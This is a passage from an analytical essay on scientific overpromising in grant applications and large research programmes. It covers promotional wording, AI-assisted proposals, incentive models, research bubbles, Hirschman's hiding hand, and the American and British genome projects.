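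But their measure of novelty cannot explain the link with funding, because novel applications were no more likely to win. Other kinds of quality, such as better experimental design, might explain it, but these are hard to adjust for because even experts disagree about them. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) examined 2,267 British applications and found an average correlation of only 0.24 between two reviewers' scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Adjusting for one reviewer's opinion would therefore still miss most of what another reviewer saw in the project.

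In the Danish data, the youngest applicants used about 50 per cent more promotional words than the oldest, men used slightly more than women, and people asking for larger sums used more than those asking for less. The researchers could adjust for these differences, but not for whether a skilled colleague had edited the draft or whether good preliminary results had made the applicant more confident.

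Peng and colleagues also ran what they call an experiment. They replaced the promotional words in each application with neutral synonyms, such as "different" for "revolutionary", and used a language model to score how positive the text was before and after. About nine in ten of the American applications scored as less positive once every promotional word was replaced. This is hardly surprising, since the words were chosen for being promotional, and no reviewer read either version. In another check, an application's overall positivity did not help predict funding after accounting for promotional words. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that such words win grants by making a better impression.

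A funder could settle the question by randomly giving reviewers either the original application or a plainer version with the same scientific content, and comparing the scores. Until someone does this, the best reading is that promotional words are associated with a slightly better chance of funding and may contribute to it. Applicants can also succeed without them, as the National Research Council's deliberately restrained report on the genome project shows.

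### Applications written with AI

Since late 2022, applicants have been able to get persuasive prose from a chatbot. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied about 4,100 applications to NIH and 1,600 to NSF from two American universities. To estimate how much of each abstract a language model had written or revised, they compared the abstract's vocabulary with that of human-written abstracts from 2021 and AI rewrites of those same abstracts. Signs of AI use rose sharply from 2023.

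They compared each scientist's applications with others by the same scientist, which removes the effect of lasting differences in ability and reputation. At NIH, applications with high use of AI were about four percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low use, but at NSF they found no detectable link. They warn that neither result shows cause and effect, because a scientist might use AI more on the projects that are easiest to fund.

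Exaggeration does not seem to be the main explanation. When Qian and colleagues removed promotional words from the analysis, their estimates of AI use hardly changed. Applications with more AI involvement also resembled projects that the same agency had recently funded, and not simply because AI had smoothed the style. An applicant who uses AI may therefore gain more from proposing something familiar than from making bigger claims, though the study did not test this directly.

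Reviewers disagree about how convincing such text is. Kamerlin argues in *Hypercompetition, score compression and AI co-authorship* that chatbots are already fairly effective at writing the parts of European fellowship applications that do not describe the research. Mari Moora of the University of Tartu, who has assessed applications to the European Research Council, told ERR News in *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* that the applications she thought AI had written were uninteresting and lacked original ideas. The council had received 7,710 applications for its early-career grants, 60 per cent more than the year before. Moora largely blamed AI for the increase, but the council had also opened the competition to many more people.

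### Academics on their own exaggeration

Word counts don't show whether applicants believe what they write. For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed about 50 senior academics at research-intensive universities in Britain and Australia about the sections of grant applications where researchers had to describe how their work would benefit society. Every application to the British research councils had to include these sections, according to *Selling Impact* (2016).

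Caulfield (2018), in *Spinning the Genome*, reports that many of the academics called their predictions "charades" and "made-up stories" that they told to get the money. *Think of Impact Statements As Maps, Not Short Stories* (Social Science Space, 2020) quotes others who spoke of lies, game-playing and "bull-dust". These cases clearly meet the definition of an overpromise, because the speakers knew they had no evidence for their claims. Clinton and Collins, by contrast, may well have believed their own forecasts.

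The interviews are good evidence that some academics knowingly exaggerate, but not of how often. About 50 academics at a few universities cannot represent two countries, and people who resented the requirement may have been especially willing to mock it. The interviewers relied on what academics said about their applications, so a word like "lies" could mean anything from an invented industrial partner to an optimistic guess. The interviews also cannot show that the exaggeration worked. The reviewers were academics too and had probably written similar statements themselves, so they may have ignored the ones they reviewed.

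The funders had also often asked for the impossible, since a researcher starting a project usually cannot know who will benefit from it, and the section could not be left blank. In *Impact ‘agenda’ or impact ‘phantom’?*, Watermeyer (2020) discusses a plan by UK Research and Innovation, which now oversees the research councils, to drop the statements in 2020. Dropping them would remove one requirement that encourages exaggeration, but competition for funding would still reward it.

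### Experiments on readers

In 2014, the French epidemiologist Isabelle Boutron and her colleagues published a randomised trial testing whether readers believe exaggerated claims. They chose abstracts of cancer trials in which the treatment had not shown a significant benefit on the main measure, but the abstract's conclusion made it sound effective. They rewrote each abstract without the exaggeration, and 300 clinicians each read one version or the other. Some of these clinicians also reviewed French national grants.

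Three years later, Kiyomi Shinohara and colleagues ran a similar trial with 622 Japanese primary-care doctors and changed only the abstracts' conclusions. In 2019 Boutron's group tested news stories about three kinds of drug study on patients and carers, with 300 people for each kind. All these readers rated the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10.

| Readers | What they read | Effect of exaggeration on the rating |
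|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Abstracts of cancer trials | 0.7 points higher |
| Japanese primary-care doctors | Abstracts of medical trials | No detectable difference |
| Patients and carers | News of laboratory or animal research | 1.7 points higher |
| Patients and carers | News of early trials in people | 1.8 points higher |
| Patients and carers | News of randomised trials | 2.3 points higher |

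Patients and carers were much easier to persuade than doctors. The Japanese doctors rated the exaggerated conclusions about one point less valid, and Boutron's clinicians rated the exaggerated trials as less rigorous even though they thought better of the treatments. Her clinicians' ratings of the study's importance and the need for another trial did not differ significantly. Those two ratings are the closest to what a grant reviewer decides, so this counts somewhat against the idea that exaggeration wins over experts. But the clinicians were reading about finished research, and a grant reviewer has no results to check a promise against.

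Fewer experiments deal with trust. In 2008 the communication researcher Jakob Jensen had about 600 people read news articles about cancer research. They trusted the scientists more when the articles reported the limitations of the research, particularly when the scientists themselves pointed them out. This suggests that candour can help a scientist's reputation, and it fits with the doctors' doubts about exaggerated abstracts. None of these experiments tested what happens when people believe a promise and later learn that it has failed, which would require following the same readers over time.

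### Broken promises and later funding

Timothy Caulfield, a professor of health law at the University of Alberta, has studied scientific hype since the late 1990s. He argues that it builds in stages, as the leaders of a field win a large budget with grand promises, individual applicants then have to match those promises, and universities and journalists add their own exaggerations. In his account, everyone involved gains in the short term and so has little reason to stop. The possible harms he lists include erosion of public trust and support for science, distorted research priorities, and patients taking up unproven treatments.

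Caulfield has good evidence that exaggeration is common. He cites a 2014 study in which Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases with the research behind them and found exaggerated health advice in 40 per cent. The same researchers found little sign that exaggerated releases attracted more news coverage, so universities may be risking their reputations for no clear gain.

His evidence that exaggeration reduces public support for science is much weaker. He cites other scholars who share the concern, but gives no measurements. His own history of genetics even counts against the claim. By his account, enthusiasts promised a revolution first in gene therapy, then in predicting disease from genes, and then in personalised medicine, replacing each promise with a new one when it failed. The funding continued for some three decades. He recalls a senior geneticist telling him to stop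 criticising personalised medicine or the money would go to stem cells. The geneticist was apparently worried about critics and rival fields rather than disappointed taxpayers.

Public opinion does not show obvious damage either. In the General Social Survey, about four in ten American adults had a great deal of confidence in the scientific community in both the 1970s and 2018, although promotional words in NIH abstracts doubled over much of that time. But confidence might have risen if scientists had been more careful, and national averages could hide a loss of trust among patients who followed one field closely.

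None of these studies shows that failed promises reduce later funding, and the programmes described earlier provide only weak evidence that they do. California's voters renewed their stem-cell agency by a narrower margin in 2020, but the pandemic makes that result hard to interpret. National agencies were reluctant to pay for the Human Brain Project less than two years after it began, so they were reacting to doubts about what it promised and how it was run rather than to a missed ten-year deadline.

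A proper test would follow many programmes that made promises with deadlines, and compare the later budgets of those that missed them with the budgets of similar programmes that met them. It would have to account for the possibility that programmes that missed their targets may also have done worse science.

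## Why applicants who compete for money overpromise

There is little evidence that scientists lose funding when their promises fail, which would help explain why many promise too much. On an economic view, applicants weigh what exaggeration might win them now against what it might lose them later. Sociologists who study expectations add that a promise creates obligations, so its funders have their own reasons to keep supporting it. Both views predict that competition for money will produce overpromises, but they differ on how easily a funder could stop them.

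### How a promise becomes an obligation

The sociology of expectations is research on how claims about the future direct money and work in the present. In *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) called expectations "performative", meaning roughly that people who believe a forecast act on it and so help bring it about. In a passage that Nerlich (2017) quotes, they wrote that expectations attract allies such as investors and regulators and build "mutually binding obligations and agendas". In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) thought expectations mattered most before anyone had shown that a technology was useful, when its backers still had to keep the investment coming.

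Suppose a group of neuroscientists says an implant could restore lost memories. A ministry pays for a research centre, a university hires three professors, and a company starts making electrodes. The ministry then writes the implant into its plans and asks for a prototype within five years. Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that promises become requirements in this way. After five years there is no prototype, but dozens of people have jobs that depend on the implant, and the officials who chose it would look foolish if they closed the centre. Almost everyone involved would rather revise the promise than abandon it.

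Joly argues in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that a promise needs an urgent problem as well as credibility. He quotes an American commerce official who said in 2004 that trying to halt progress in nanotechnology would be unethical, because the technology might feed the hungry and enable the blind to see. Koshland had made much the same argument for the genome project 15 years earlier.

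Joly also describes how a promise can close off alternatives. Molecular biologists promoted genetically modified crops as the answer to world hunger and presented conventional plant breeding as an old technology that could produce no further gains. Research concentrated on modified crops, while approaches based on ecology fell behind. That made it hard to tell whether modified crops had advanced further because they were better or because they had received more support.

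The evidence for this account is mostly case histories. They make it plausible that promises bind people, but they can't show how often a field that fails to deliver loses its funding, because scholars are less likely to study fields that disappeared.

### How fields outbid one another

Whole disciplines compete for money, just as individual scientists do. *Controlling new knowledge* (Salter and Salter, 2017) describes an "inflationary spiral" in biomedical research. Governments want to know what health and economic benefits they will get, so a field that promises less than its rivals risks losing its share of funding. Its leaders raise their claims, and the rivals raise theirs in response. But a bigger promise is more likely to fail, so the leaders also need a new reason for support before the failure becomes obvious.

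Salter and Salter's main example is bioinformatics, the use of computers to store and analyse biological data. In the 2000s British official reports described genomics as "painfully slow" to help patients. Bioinformatics let the field's leaders explain the delay and make a new promise that the benefits would come once computers could make sense of the data. In February 2014 the British government announced £32 million for bioinformatics. Salter and Salter doubt that genomics would have kept its political momentum beyond the late 1990s without it.

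That is impossible to check, even with their 32 interviews with scientists and policymakers in Britain, China and India. Geneticists also needed the software. The promise of bioinformatics was convenient for genomics, but it was also technically sound, and a funder would have been wrong to dismiss it as a mere excuse.

Renewed promises are sometimes narrower than earlier ones but more urgent. Sturdy found that when Britain launched its 100,000 Genomes Project in 2012, officials hardly mentioned common diseases, which had dominated earlier promises. They spoke instead of transforming care for people with cancer and rare diseases, and said the results would arrive much sooner.

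Promoters can even use a failure as a reason to ask for more money. Pesch (2019) argues in *Democracy versus innovation* that they blame too little money, too much legislation or an unready society, and that few people question their credibility. Joly makes a similar criticism of the "hype cycle", a chart by the consultancy Gartner in which excitement about a new technology peaks, collapses into disillusionment and then slowly recovers. If disappointment is just a natural stage, nobody has to answer for the promise that caused it. Collins's First Law of Technology has the same drawback.

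### When exaggeration pays

It takes almost no effort to make a claim about distant benefits, and a funder may not be able to check it for many years.

A team is applying for a $10 million award. It has a 20 per cent chance of winning if it describes its project honestly and a 30 per cent chance if it exaggerates, so exaggerating is worth 10 per cent of $10 million, or $1 million. The team also thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the funder will eventually discover the exaggeration, which would cost the team $5 million in later grants. The expected loss is $1.25 million, which would be enough to keep the team honest if it came at once.

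But the funder checks only after ten years. If the team discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, a dollar lost in ten years counts as about 61 cents today, so the expected loss shrinks to $0.77 million and exaggerating is profitable. If the funder checked after four years, the expected loss would be about $1.03 million and the team would expect to lose slightly by exaggerating. The break-even point is a little over four and a half years.

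In general, exaggeration pays when

ΔP × A > q × L ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

ΔP is the increase in the chance of winning, A the size of the award, q the chance of a penalty, L the size of the penalty, r the discount rate and t the number of years until the check.

The funder in this example is stricter than the 25 per cent risk of a penalty suggests. That is the risk on the day of the application, when the team has only a 30 per cent chance of winning, and the funder has nothing to check if the team loses. It would therefore have to penalise about five out of six winners that exaggerated. If it penalised only one in four, the expected loss would be at most $0.375 million, and the team would gain by exaggerating however early the funder checked.

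In practice, people who make promises may care even less about having them checked years later than the 5 per cent rate implies. A scientist near retirement will not need another grant in ten years, and an American president who promises a cure in ten years will almost certainly have left office by then.

The model predicts that people will be careful about claims that someone can check soon and bolder about the rest. The genome project fits this prediction, since its leaders forecast their sequencing output accurately and overestimated the medical benefits. But sequencing was much easier to forecast than medicine, so the same pattern would have appeared even if everyone had been trying to be accurate.

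Few applicants make this calculation consciously. In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, a study of large construction projects, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) argue that some planners deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to win tough competitions for money. They suspect that many others convince themselves of the figures they need, and that planners can't always tell which they are doing.

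Competition can also produce overpromises without any bias. Suppose that 100 teams have equally good projects, and each makes an honest guess at the benefits. Some guesses will be too high and others too low. A funder that picks the ten highest will fund ten projects that promised too much.

To discourage exaggeration, a funder could check claims sooner and cut the budgets of teams that had exaggerated. On the economic view, this should work if the cuts are large and likely enough. The sociologists would expect the funder to struggle to make the cuts, because by then its own officials and partners would depend on the promise. The Human Brain Project fits their prediction better, since it received about four-fifths of its planned EU money even though its own mediators had called its main goal overly ambitious.

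### When every applicant exaggerates

A funder that knows applicants exaggerate can discount every claim. For example, three teams whose projects would produce benefits of $60 million, $50 million and $40 million might each claim double. The funder would halve each figure and still rank the projects correctly.

If the best team claims an honest $60 million, the funder halves this to $30 million and ranks the team last. The best project then goes unfunded, which hurts both the team and the funder. Next time the team will probably double its figure like everyone else.

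Discounting also works only if everyone exaggerates by the same factor. If the weakest team tripled its figure while the others doubled theirs, the funder's estimate for it would be $60 million, the same as for the best team. And if all three teams promised to "transform medicine", the funder would learn nothing from the promises and would have to choose on other grounds.

*Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* describes a similar trap in the number of proposals scientists submit. It compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Each scientist gains by submitting more proposals and would lose out by being the only one to stop. But the pool of money stays the same, so when everyone does this, they spend more time writing and reviewing for about the same chance of success.

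Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, worked out how large this kind of waste could be. In their model, a funder wants the best projects but sees only the proposals. Each scientist chooses how strong a proposal to write, x, so as to maximise

(v₀ + v) η(x) − (1 − k) c(v, x)

Here v is the scientific value of the project, v₀ is any private reward for winning, such as promotion, and η(x) is the chance that a proposal of strength x will win. The research the scientist could have done in the time she spends writing is c, and k is the share of this loss that she recovers because writing sharpens her ideas.

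The simplest case is one in which reviewers rank the proposals perfectly. Every winner then has to write a proposal just strong enough that the best of the losers would not find it worth matching. If the funder can support fewer people, the best loser has a better project and would work harder to win, so the winners have to work harder too. With Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative numbers, the wasted effort in this case, as a share of the value of the funded research, comes to:

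| Scientists who win funding | No private reward | With a private reward |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 58% | 87% |
| 15% | 78% | 105% |

In the bottom right-hand case, science would gain more if the funder gave out the money at random. Gross and Bergstrom chose the numbers for illustration, so the table doesn't measure waste at any real funder. But they do show that waste inevitably cuts into the gain from each grant when very few proposals are funded.

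They modelled effort, not exaggeration. In their model, competition picks out good projects because a strong proposal takes less work to write when the idea is good. For example, a scientist whose method works can easily include a convincing early result. A promise to cure a disease in 20 years takes the same few words whether the project is good or bad, so it can't help reviewers tell the two apart.

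Gross and Bergstrom suggest a partial lottery, in which reviewers only decide which proposals are good enough and the funder then draws the winners at random. Applicants would have less reason to polish a proposal once it was good enough, and probably less reason to exaggerate, but the funded projects would be slightly worse on average. They also suggest funding people for their past work. A broken promise would then do more harm to an applicant's chances of later funding if reviewers counted it as part of the record, but newcomers would be at a disadvantage because they have no record.

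### Research bubbles

In a financial bubble, prices rise far above what the assets are worth because buyers expect prices to keep rising. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) applies the word "bubble" to any activity in which excessive public or political expectations lead to "unreasonable investment and efforts".

Pedersen (2014) argues in *Overhyped and concentrated investments in research funding* that bubbles in research funding harm science. He says they form when too many grants go to too few research areas and scientists follow the money. Each scientist or official may privately doubt a programme but wrongly believe that everyone else is convinced, so nobody objects. Other fields then go short of money and ideas, and the public may eventually lose confidence in science. His examples include neuroscience and the Human Brain Project.

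Pedersen's mechanism is plausible, but his evidence for it is indirect. He mentions a drug company that could reproduce only six of 53 landmark cancer studies. This alarming result shows that published findings were unreliable, but those in an unfashionable field could be just as unreliable. A research bubble is also hard to identify while it is happening, because nobody knows what a field is worth, and heavy spending on a promising one may be sensible.

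Gisler, Sornette and Woodard take nearly the opposite view in *Exuberant innovation* (2010). They describe the genome project as a "social bubble", in which enthusiasts encouraged one another to commit more than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify, and they think this helped. An index of American biotechnology shares almost quadrupled between 1998 and March 2000. To separate this rise from the wider boom in technology shares, they divided the index by the Nasdaq, a broader index full of technology companies. The ratio was roughly flat until the end of November 1999, then rose sharply for about three months before the crash.

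In their view, the private competition made the public project finish sooner and at less cost, although many investors lost money. They suggest governments could use such bubbles to draw private money into long-term research. *Bubbles in Society* (2008) makes a similar case about the Apollo programme, arguing that over-optimism makes society willing to take risks by leading people to forget them.

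The share prices suggest that investors were unusually excited about biotechnology for a few months, but not that the genome project was the reason. They provide no information about how the project began. Its first budgets were small, and the congressional staff who handled them barely remembered them, which does not sound like a bubble. Gisler and colleagues also treat the slow arrival of new medicines as confirmation that expectations had been excessive, but to show this they would need evidence of what investors could have known at the time.

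Their advice to governments also has an ethical problem. An investor who knowingly gambles on a new technology has little to complain about if it fails. But if officials encouraged him to expect quick profits that they thought unlikely, he would in effect be paying for public research without having agreed to.

### Hirschman's hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the best-known defence of undue optimism in *Development Projects Observed* (1967), a study of 11 large development projects. He thought planners typically underestimated both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve them. If they had seen only the difficulties, they would never have started. He called this helpful ignorance the hiding hand.

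One of Hirschman's favourite examples was the Karnaphuli paper mill in what was then East Pakistan. It ran on local bamboo, which unexpectedly flowered and died some years after the mill opened. The managers found bamboo elsewhere and began research on other fast-growing plants. If the planners had known the bamboo would die, they might never have built the mill.

Hirschman described two ways planners make a project look easier than it is. They may present it as a copy of something that already worked elsewhere, or as a comprehensive programme for which experts have found all the answers. President Obama came close to the first when he cited the genome project's economic return to promote brain research.

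Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 large infrastructure projects in 104 countries. On average, costs were 39 per cent higher than planners had estimated and benefits were 10 per cent lower. Of the 327 projects with figures for both, only 22 per cent had benefits that exceeded the estimate by more than costs did. They called the pattern in the other 78 per cent the malevolent hiding hand. They found some striking successes, such as a German light-rail line that cost 78 per cent more than planned but had benefits 158 per cent above the estimate. Hirschman had also expected planners to learn from experience, but cost overruns did not shrink over the decades and benefit shortfalls grew.

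The test has some weaknesses. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein measured benefits by use in the first year, such as the number of rail passengers, although they cite evidence that a poor first year usually predicts poor later ones. They also compared percentages, which can mislead. If planners expected to spend $100 million for benefits of $300 million, but spent $200 million and got $450 million, the net benefit would be $250 million instead of the expected $200 million. Yet the project would count against Hirschman, because costs exceeded the forecast by 100 per cent and benefits by only 50. This objection doesn't apply to the typical project, though, because benefits usually fell short of the forecast.

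In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, a reply to critics, Flyvbjerg (2018) accepts that the hiding hand sometimes exists but maintains that it is not typical. The evidence supports him for the infrastructure projects he studied.

Research may be different, because a few successes can pay for many failures. Any number of people can use a scientific discovery, whereas a railway can carry only so many passengers. If a funder spent $10 million on each of 100 projects, and one produced $2 billion, it would double its money even though the other 99 produced nothing.

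Even so, the applicants would not need to mislead anyone. Each could honestly ask for $10 million in exchange for a one per cent chance of producing $2 billion, which is worth $20 million on average. The hiding hand would be useful only if the funder was too cautious to accept those odds. Some funders probably are, but Congress increased the genome project's budget after the committee that redesigned the project admitted in 1988 that the necessary methods did not yet exist.

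## Whether large promises let programmes drift

A promise that wins money for a research programme stays on record afterwards, and its managers may later use it to defend a change of purpose. Anyone who accuses a programme of this licensed drift has to show four things:

1. A broad promise helped the programme win support.
2. The work later moved away from the purpose it was funded for.
3. People used the promise to defend the move.
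4. A narrower promise would have made the move harder.

Budgets, speeches and progress reports can settle much of this, but they can't show what would have happened under a narrower promise. Suppose an institute wins $50 million to "defeat childhood blindness" and spends half of it on a general centre for eye imaging. If it had promised only to treat one named disease, its funders might have refused to pay for the centre. They might also have paid for it anyway, because researchers had by then concluded that better imaging had to come first. Or they might have rejected the narrower proposal at the outset, leaving no programme to drift.

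### What held the genome project in place

The genome project is a poor example of drift, partly because Congress made the agencies write down their plans. Aides to Senator Lawton Chiles, whose subcommittee funded NIH, added a request for an "optimal strategy" to a report accompanying the 1989 budget. At a retreat at Cold Spring Harbor in August 1989, the agencies' advisers set goals for each of the project's tasks. The five-year plan of 1990 followed that format.

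Besides setting sequencing targets, NIH and the U.S. Department of Energy committed to placing a landmark about every 100,000 base pairs along each chromosome, and to supporting about 600 trainees a year by the fifth year. They favoured defining each landmark by a short, unique stretch of DNA, so that any laboratory could check another's map.

In the plan, the agencies also wrote that they would not consider sequencing even one entire human chromosome until the price fell to 50 cents a base. Sequencing cost $2 to $5 a base in 1990, so the human sequence alone would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion, or two to five times the budget for the whole project. A director who wanted to start early, perhaps to have something impressive to announce, would have had to break a written commitment.

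Cook-Deegan called this a "remarkably forthright strategy", and a bold one, since support for the project might disappear if a technical obstacle suddenly arose. He also thought that the project was under more pressure to produce results than most biomedical research because it had no patient lobby.

In 1993, two years before the original goals fell due, the agencies replaced them with a new set that ran to September 1998. Collins and Galas, in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, wrote that the project was on track. An article on the U.S. Department of Energy's genome project site reported that the original goals were well within reach, even though Congress had never provided the $200 million a year that the planners had assumed. That was true of the genetic map, which researchers finished a year early, but too optimistic for the physical map. The agencies had originally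 wanted a landmark every 100,000 base pairs, or about 30,000 in all, by September 1995. A leading map published that December had only about 15,000. By then the deadline had moved to 1998, so the project had not officially missed it. Comparing the two plans reveals a delay rather than drift.

The medical promise was much looser and had no date. The agencies wrote that the project would bring its "maximal benefit" only if other research accompanied it. This was true, but it also meant that nobody running the project would have to answer for it if the promised treatments did not appear. In practice, the managers had little chance to exploit this, because Congress could check their maps and costs every year.

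The genome programme did take on one purpose beyond maps and sequences, which was to study the ethical implications. In October 1988 James Watson, the new head of NIH's genome office, said NIH should spend some of its genome money on this, and his advisers later agreed to set aside 3 per cent. At a hearing in November 1989, Senator Al Gore asked a Department of Energy official whether his department had made a similar commitment. It had not, and Gore strongly suggested that it should. This widened the programme, but because a senator had asked for it in public, nobody needed to stretch a promise about disease to justify it.

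### Yeast and worms in a human project

In its first five years, the Human Genome Project was supposed to sequence about 10 million base pairs of human DNA and about 20 million from other species. A taxpayer who knew only the project's name might have wondered why it included other species. These were model organisms, which biologists study because they are easier to experiment on than people. The agencies named the bacterium E. coli, yeast, a fruit fly, a small worm and the mouse.

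The scientific reasons were good. Most of these organisms have much smaller genomes than humans, so researchers could use them to test their methods. The worm's genome, for example, has about 100 million base pairs, roughly the size of a small human chromosome. Biologists also needed experiments on other species to work out what human genes did. And they could find important stretches of human DNA by looking for those that had changed little since humans and mice diverged.

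Olson is frank that there were political reasons too. The 1988 committee insisted that the project include other species, but it deliberately kept *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* as the title of its report, which made the other organisms part of the main project and not an optional extra. He writes that before the project it was always difficult to explain to politicians why yeast research mattered, and that afterwards its link to medicine was secure. Olson had spent ten years mapping the yeast genome, so he was also looking after his own field.

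The yeast research never moved away from the project's purpose, although it comes close to drift that a large promise allowed. Having "human" in the project's title helped to pay for this research, which by Olson's account was harder to fund without it. Leroy Hood had included yeast and bacteria in the proposal he gave the Department of Energy's advisers in February 1987, before Congress had set aside any money. The committee's report and the five-year plan both openly recommended studying model organisms and gave reasons.

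The extra cost was also limited. Olson estimates that the most attractive model-organism genomes together were less than a tenth the size of the human genome. He must be leaving out the mouse, whose genome is nearly as large as ours, but the agencies' specific goals for the mouse in 1990 covered only mapping. The human project also benefited. Robert Waterston and John Sulston later ran two of its largest sequencing centres, and Olson doubts that they would have made major commitments to it without the chance to sequence the worm first. Including model organisms was sound design, even if the committee chose the title partly for its effect on politicians.

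### A narrow task that a committee stretched

Olson also took part in a later study that offers rare evidence on whether narrow terms hold people to a purpose. In October 2009 he and two other scientists were at a meeting of advisers to Illumina, which makes sequencing machines. They discussed using molecular data to classify diseases in a new way, and then persuaded NIH to pay for a National Research Council study of the idea. Olson disclosed his connection with Illumina to NIH, the council and the other committee members.

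The written task that NIH and the council negotiated for the committee concerned the new classification and did not mention precision medicine. Such documents are almost impossible to change once agreed, according to Olson, and the council's staff have to make sure that committees keep to them. The members still went well beyond their task. They recommended reorganising research and medical care around a shared, constantly updated store of patients' data, and called their 2011 report *Toward Precision Medicine*. Olson recalls that they kept to the task closely enough to pass the council's review, "but strained at the leash throughout". President Obama took the name "precision medicine" for his initiative four years later.

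So a narrow task made the move only slightly harder. But the committee had an easier time than a research programme would, because it was producing a report, and such studies typically cost $1 million at most. Redirecting hundreds of millions of dollars within a programme would mean getting past auditors and rival claimants. The members also had a respectable reason for going further, as they had concluded that molecular data would not have a major effect on ordinary medicine until research and care had developed together for decades.

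Olson writes that by 2011 it was time to deliver on the 1988 committee's promise of progress in medicine. The promise was modest but had no end date, so he could still use it 23 years later to argue for a new effort. He points out that scientists could achieve the genome project's goals and celebrate, but nobody can achieve better health at an affordable cost once and for all. It would be hard to show that such an open-ended programme had drifted, since almost any medical research would fit its purpose.

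### From common diseases to rare ones in Britain

When President Clinton announced the draft genome in 2000, Tony Blair joined him by satellite and spoke of a revolution in medicine that would far surpass the discovery of antibiotics. British policy then changed direction, as Sturdy describes in his 2025 study. These were some of the main steps:

| Date | What began | What supporters hoped for |
|---|---|---|
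| 2003 | Extra money for genetics laboratories in the National Health Service (NHS) | Capacity for the many genetic tests they expected doctors to need |
| 2005 | Recruitment for UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' DNA and health data | The genetic causes of common diseases |
| 2012 | The 100,000 Genomes Project, with £100 million at first | Better care for cancer and rare diseases, and a British genomics industry |
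| 2018 | The NHS Genomic Medicine Service | Sequencing as a normal part of care |

Specialists in rare diseases and cancer had been making progress throughout this period, but policymakers rarely looked to them for discoveries. Even the laboratory funding of 2003 was mainly for handling tests that would follow from discoveries made elsewhere. The government turned to these specialists after GWAS failed to find variants with large effects on most common diseases.

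The shift from common to rare diseases is weak evidence that large promises let programmes drift, because UK Biobank went on studying common diseases and the 100,000 Genomes Project had its own budget and announcement. Ministers could start a new programme without having to defend a change of purpose in an existing one. Someone with heart disease who had believed Blair could reasonably have felt forgotten, but a narrower promise in 2000 would probably not have stopped ministers, and sequencing had proved more useful for rare diseases.

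The economic promises seem to have been part of the case for the research from early on, rather than a change of aim after the medicine had disappointed officials. In 2003, four years before the main GWAS results, a report by government and industry already listed more jobs and higher tax revenue among the benefits of opening the NHS to research. Sturdy argues that economic promises were at least as important as medical ones in shaping policy from the beginning.

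Commercial aims became more prominent. In 2012 Prime Minister David Cameron wrote that he wanted Britain to lead the world in genomics, an "emerging industrial sector". The government gave the 100,000 Genomes Project to Genomics England, a company owned by the Department of Health. In 2014 Genomics England agreed to pay Illumina £78 million for sequencing, and Illumina invested about £160 million in return. *The UK's 100,000 Genomes Project* (Samuel and Farsides, 2017) reports an expectation that the project would double Britain's 10 per cent share of an £8 billion world market, adding £800 million.

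Sturdy (2017), in *Personalised Medicine and the Economy of Biotechnological Promise*, had already argued that promises help to set the aims of research as well as win funding for it. He thought that commercial promises led researchers to favour expensive new treatments over unprofitable prevention and better use of older drugs. Such promises may tie research too closely to what companies can sell, which is a different problem from the drift that vague promises may allow.

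### The target of 100,000 genomes

Like the American genome project, the 100,000 Genomes Project had a numerical target that anyone could check and a medical promise that was much harder to test. Policymakers wanted to sequence 100,000 genomes from about 70,000 NHS patients by 2017, and they said the project would transform care.

Samuel and Farsides interviewed 20 people connected with Genomics England in the summer of 2016, when the project was about halfway through its allotted time and had sequenced roughly 17 per cent of the planned genomes. Some called the policymakers' expectations "overpromised". They said reading DNA had become fairly easy, but hospitals still had to find patients, obtain their consent and collect samples. This was not a priority for many hospitals with serious money problems. Recruiting cancer patients was especially slow, partly because busy clinical staff did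 it instead of research nurses.

Other interviewees, and sometimes the same ones, thought the high expectations helped by giving people a reason to overcome these obstacles. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. A board member and the head of ethics at Genomics England helped supply the names of interviewees, and the interviews could not show how fast the work would have gone with a lower target.

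The 100,000 Genomes Project sequenced its 100,000th genome in December 2018, about a year late. The target kept attention on recruitment and sequencing, and made it harder to abandon the sequencing quietly. But it did not measure what patients got out of the project, and it did little to protect those waiting for an answer. In early 2017, the project had sequenced just over 17,000 genomes but had analysed or returned results for far fewer.

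### What officials wanted from patients

Patients who join a study like this give time and samples, and some put up with the side effects of experimental treatments. They may also hope for an answer they never get. NHS leaders told them that some would get a quicker diagnosis or a better-matched cancer treatment, and that others would contribute to knowledge that could help people with similar diseases.

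Sturdy found that officials increasingly saw patients and their data as an economic resource as well. The NHS gradually broadened the consent it asked for, from specified uses of people's data to any research use, and then to being contacted about further studies. Officials knew from early consultations that many people who willingly shared data with the NHS disliked companies profiting from it. One response was to explain industry's role better. In a 2017 report, England's Chief Medical Officer wrote of "helping patients to understand" that sharing data would bring them direct benefits.

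Sturdy worried more about the same report's suggestion that genomic medicine might require doctors to rethink part of the approach clinical geneticists have taken since the 1970s. Largely as a reaction against eugenics, clinical geneticists have tried to help patients make their own decisions without steering them. Sturdy feared that doctors would end up steering patients towards research that served the government's economic aims.

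He acknowledges that this was a brief passage near the end of a long report, and he does not show that doctors acted on it. He also suggests that a sentence listing treatment last among the benefits to society may show the Chief Medical Officer's priorities, but this is weak evidence. A better example is a statement of principles for rare diseases from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on which treatments to pay for. The statement referred to creating an attractive environment for researchers, developers and drug companies, but did not mention patients.

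The broader consent is the closest British example of a large promise letting a programme drift. Patients shared their data because officials had promised benefits to them or to the public, and officials could describe commercial research as a public benefit too. In this case a narrower promise would have made the change harder, because consent forms, unlike speeches, restrict what researchers can do. If a patient has agreed only to research on her own disease, a company that wants her data for something else has to ask her again.

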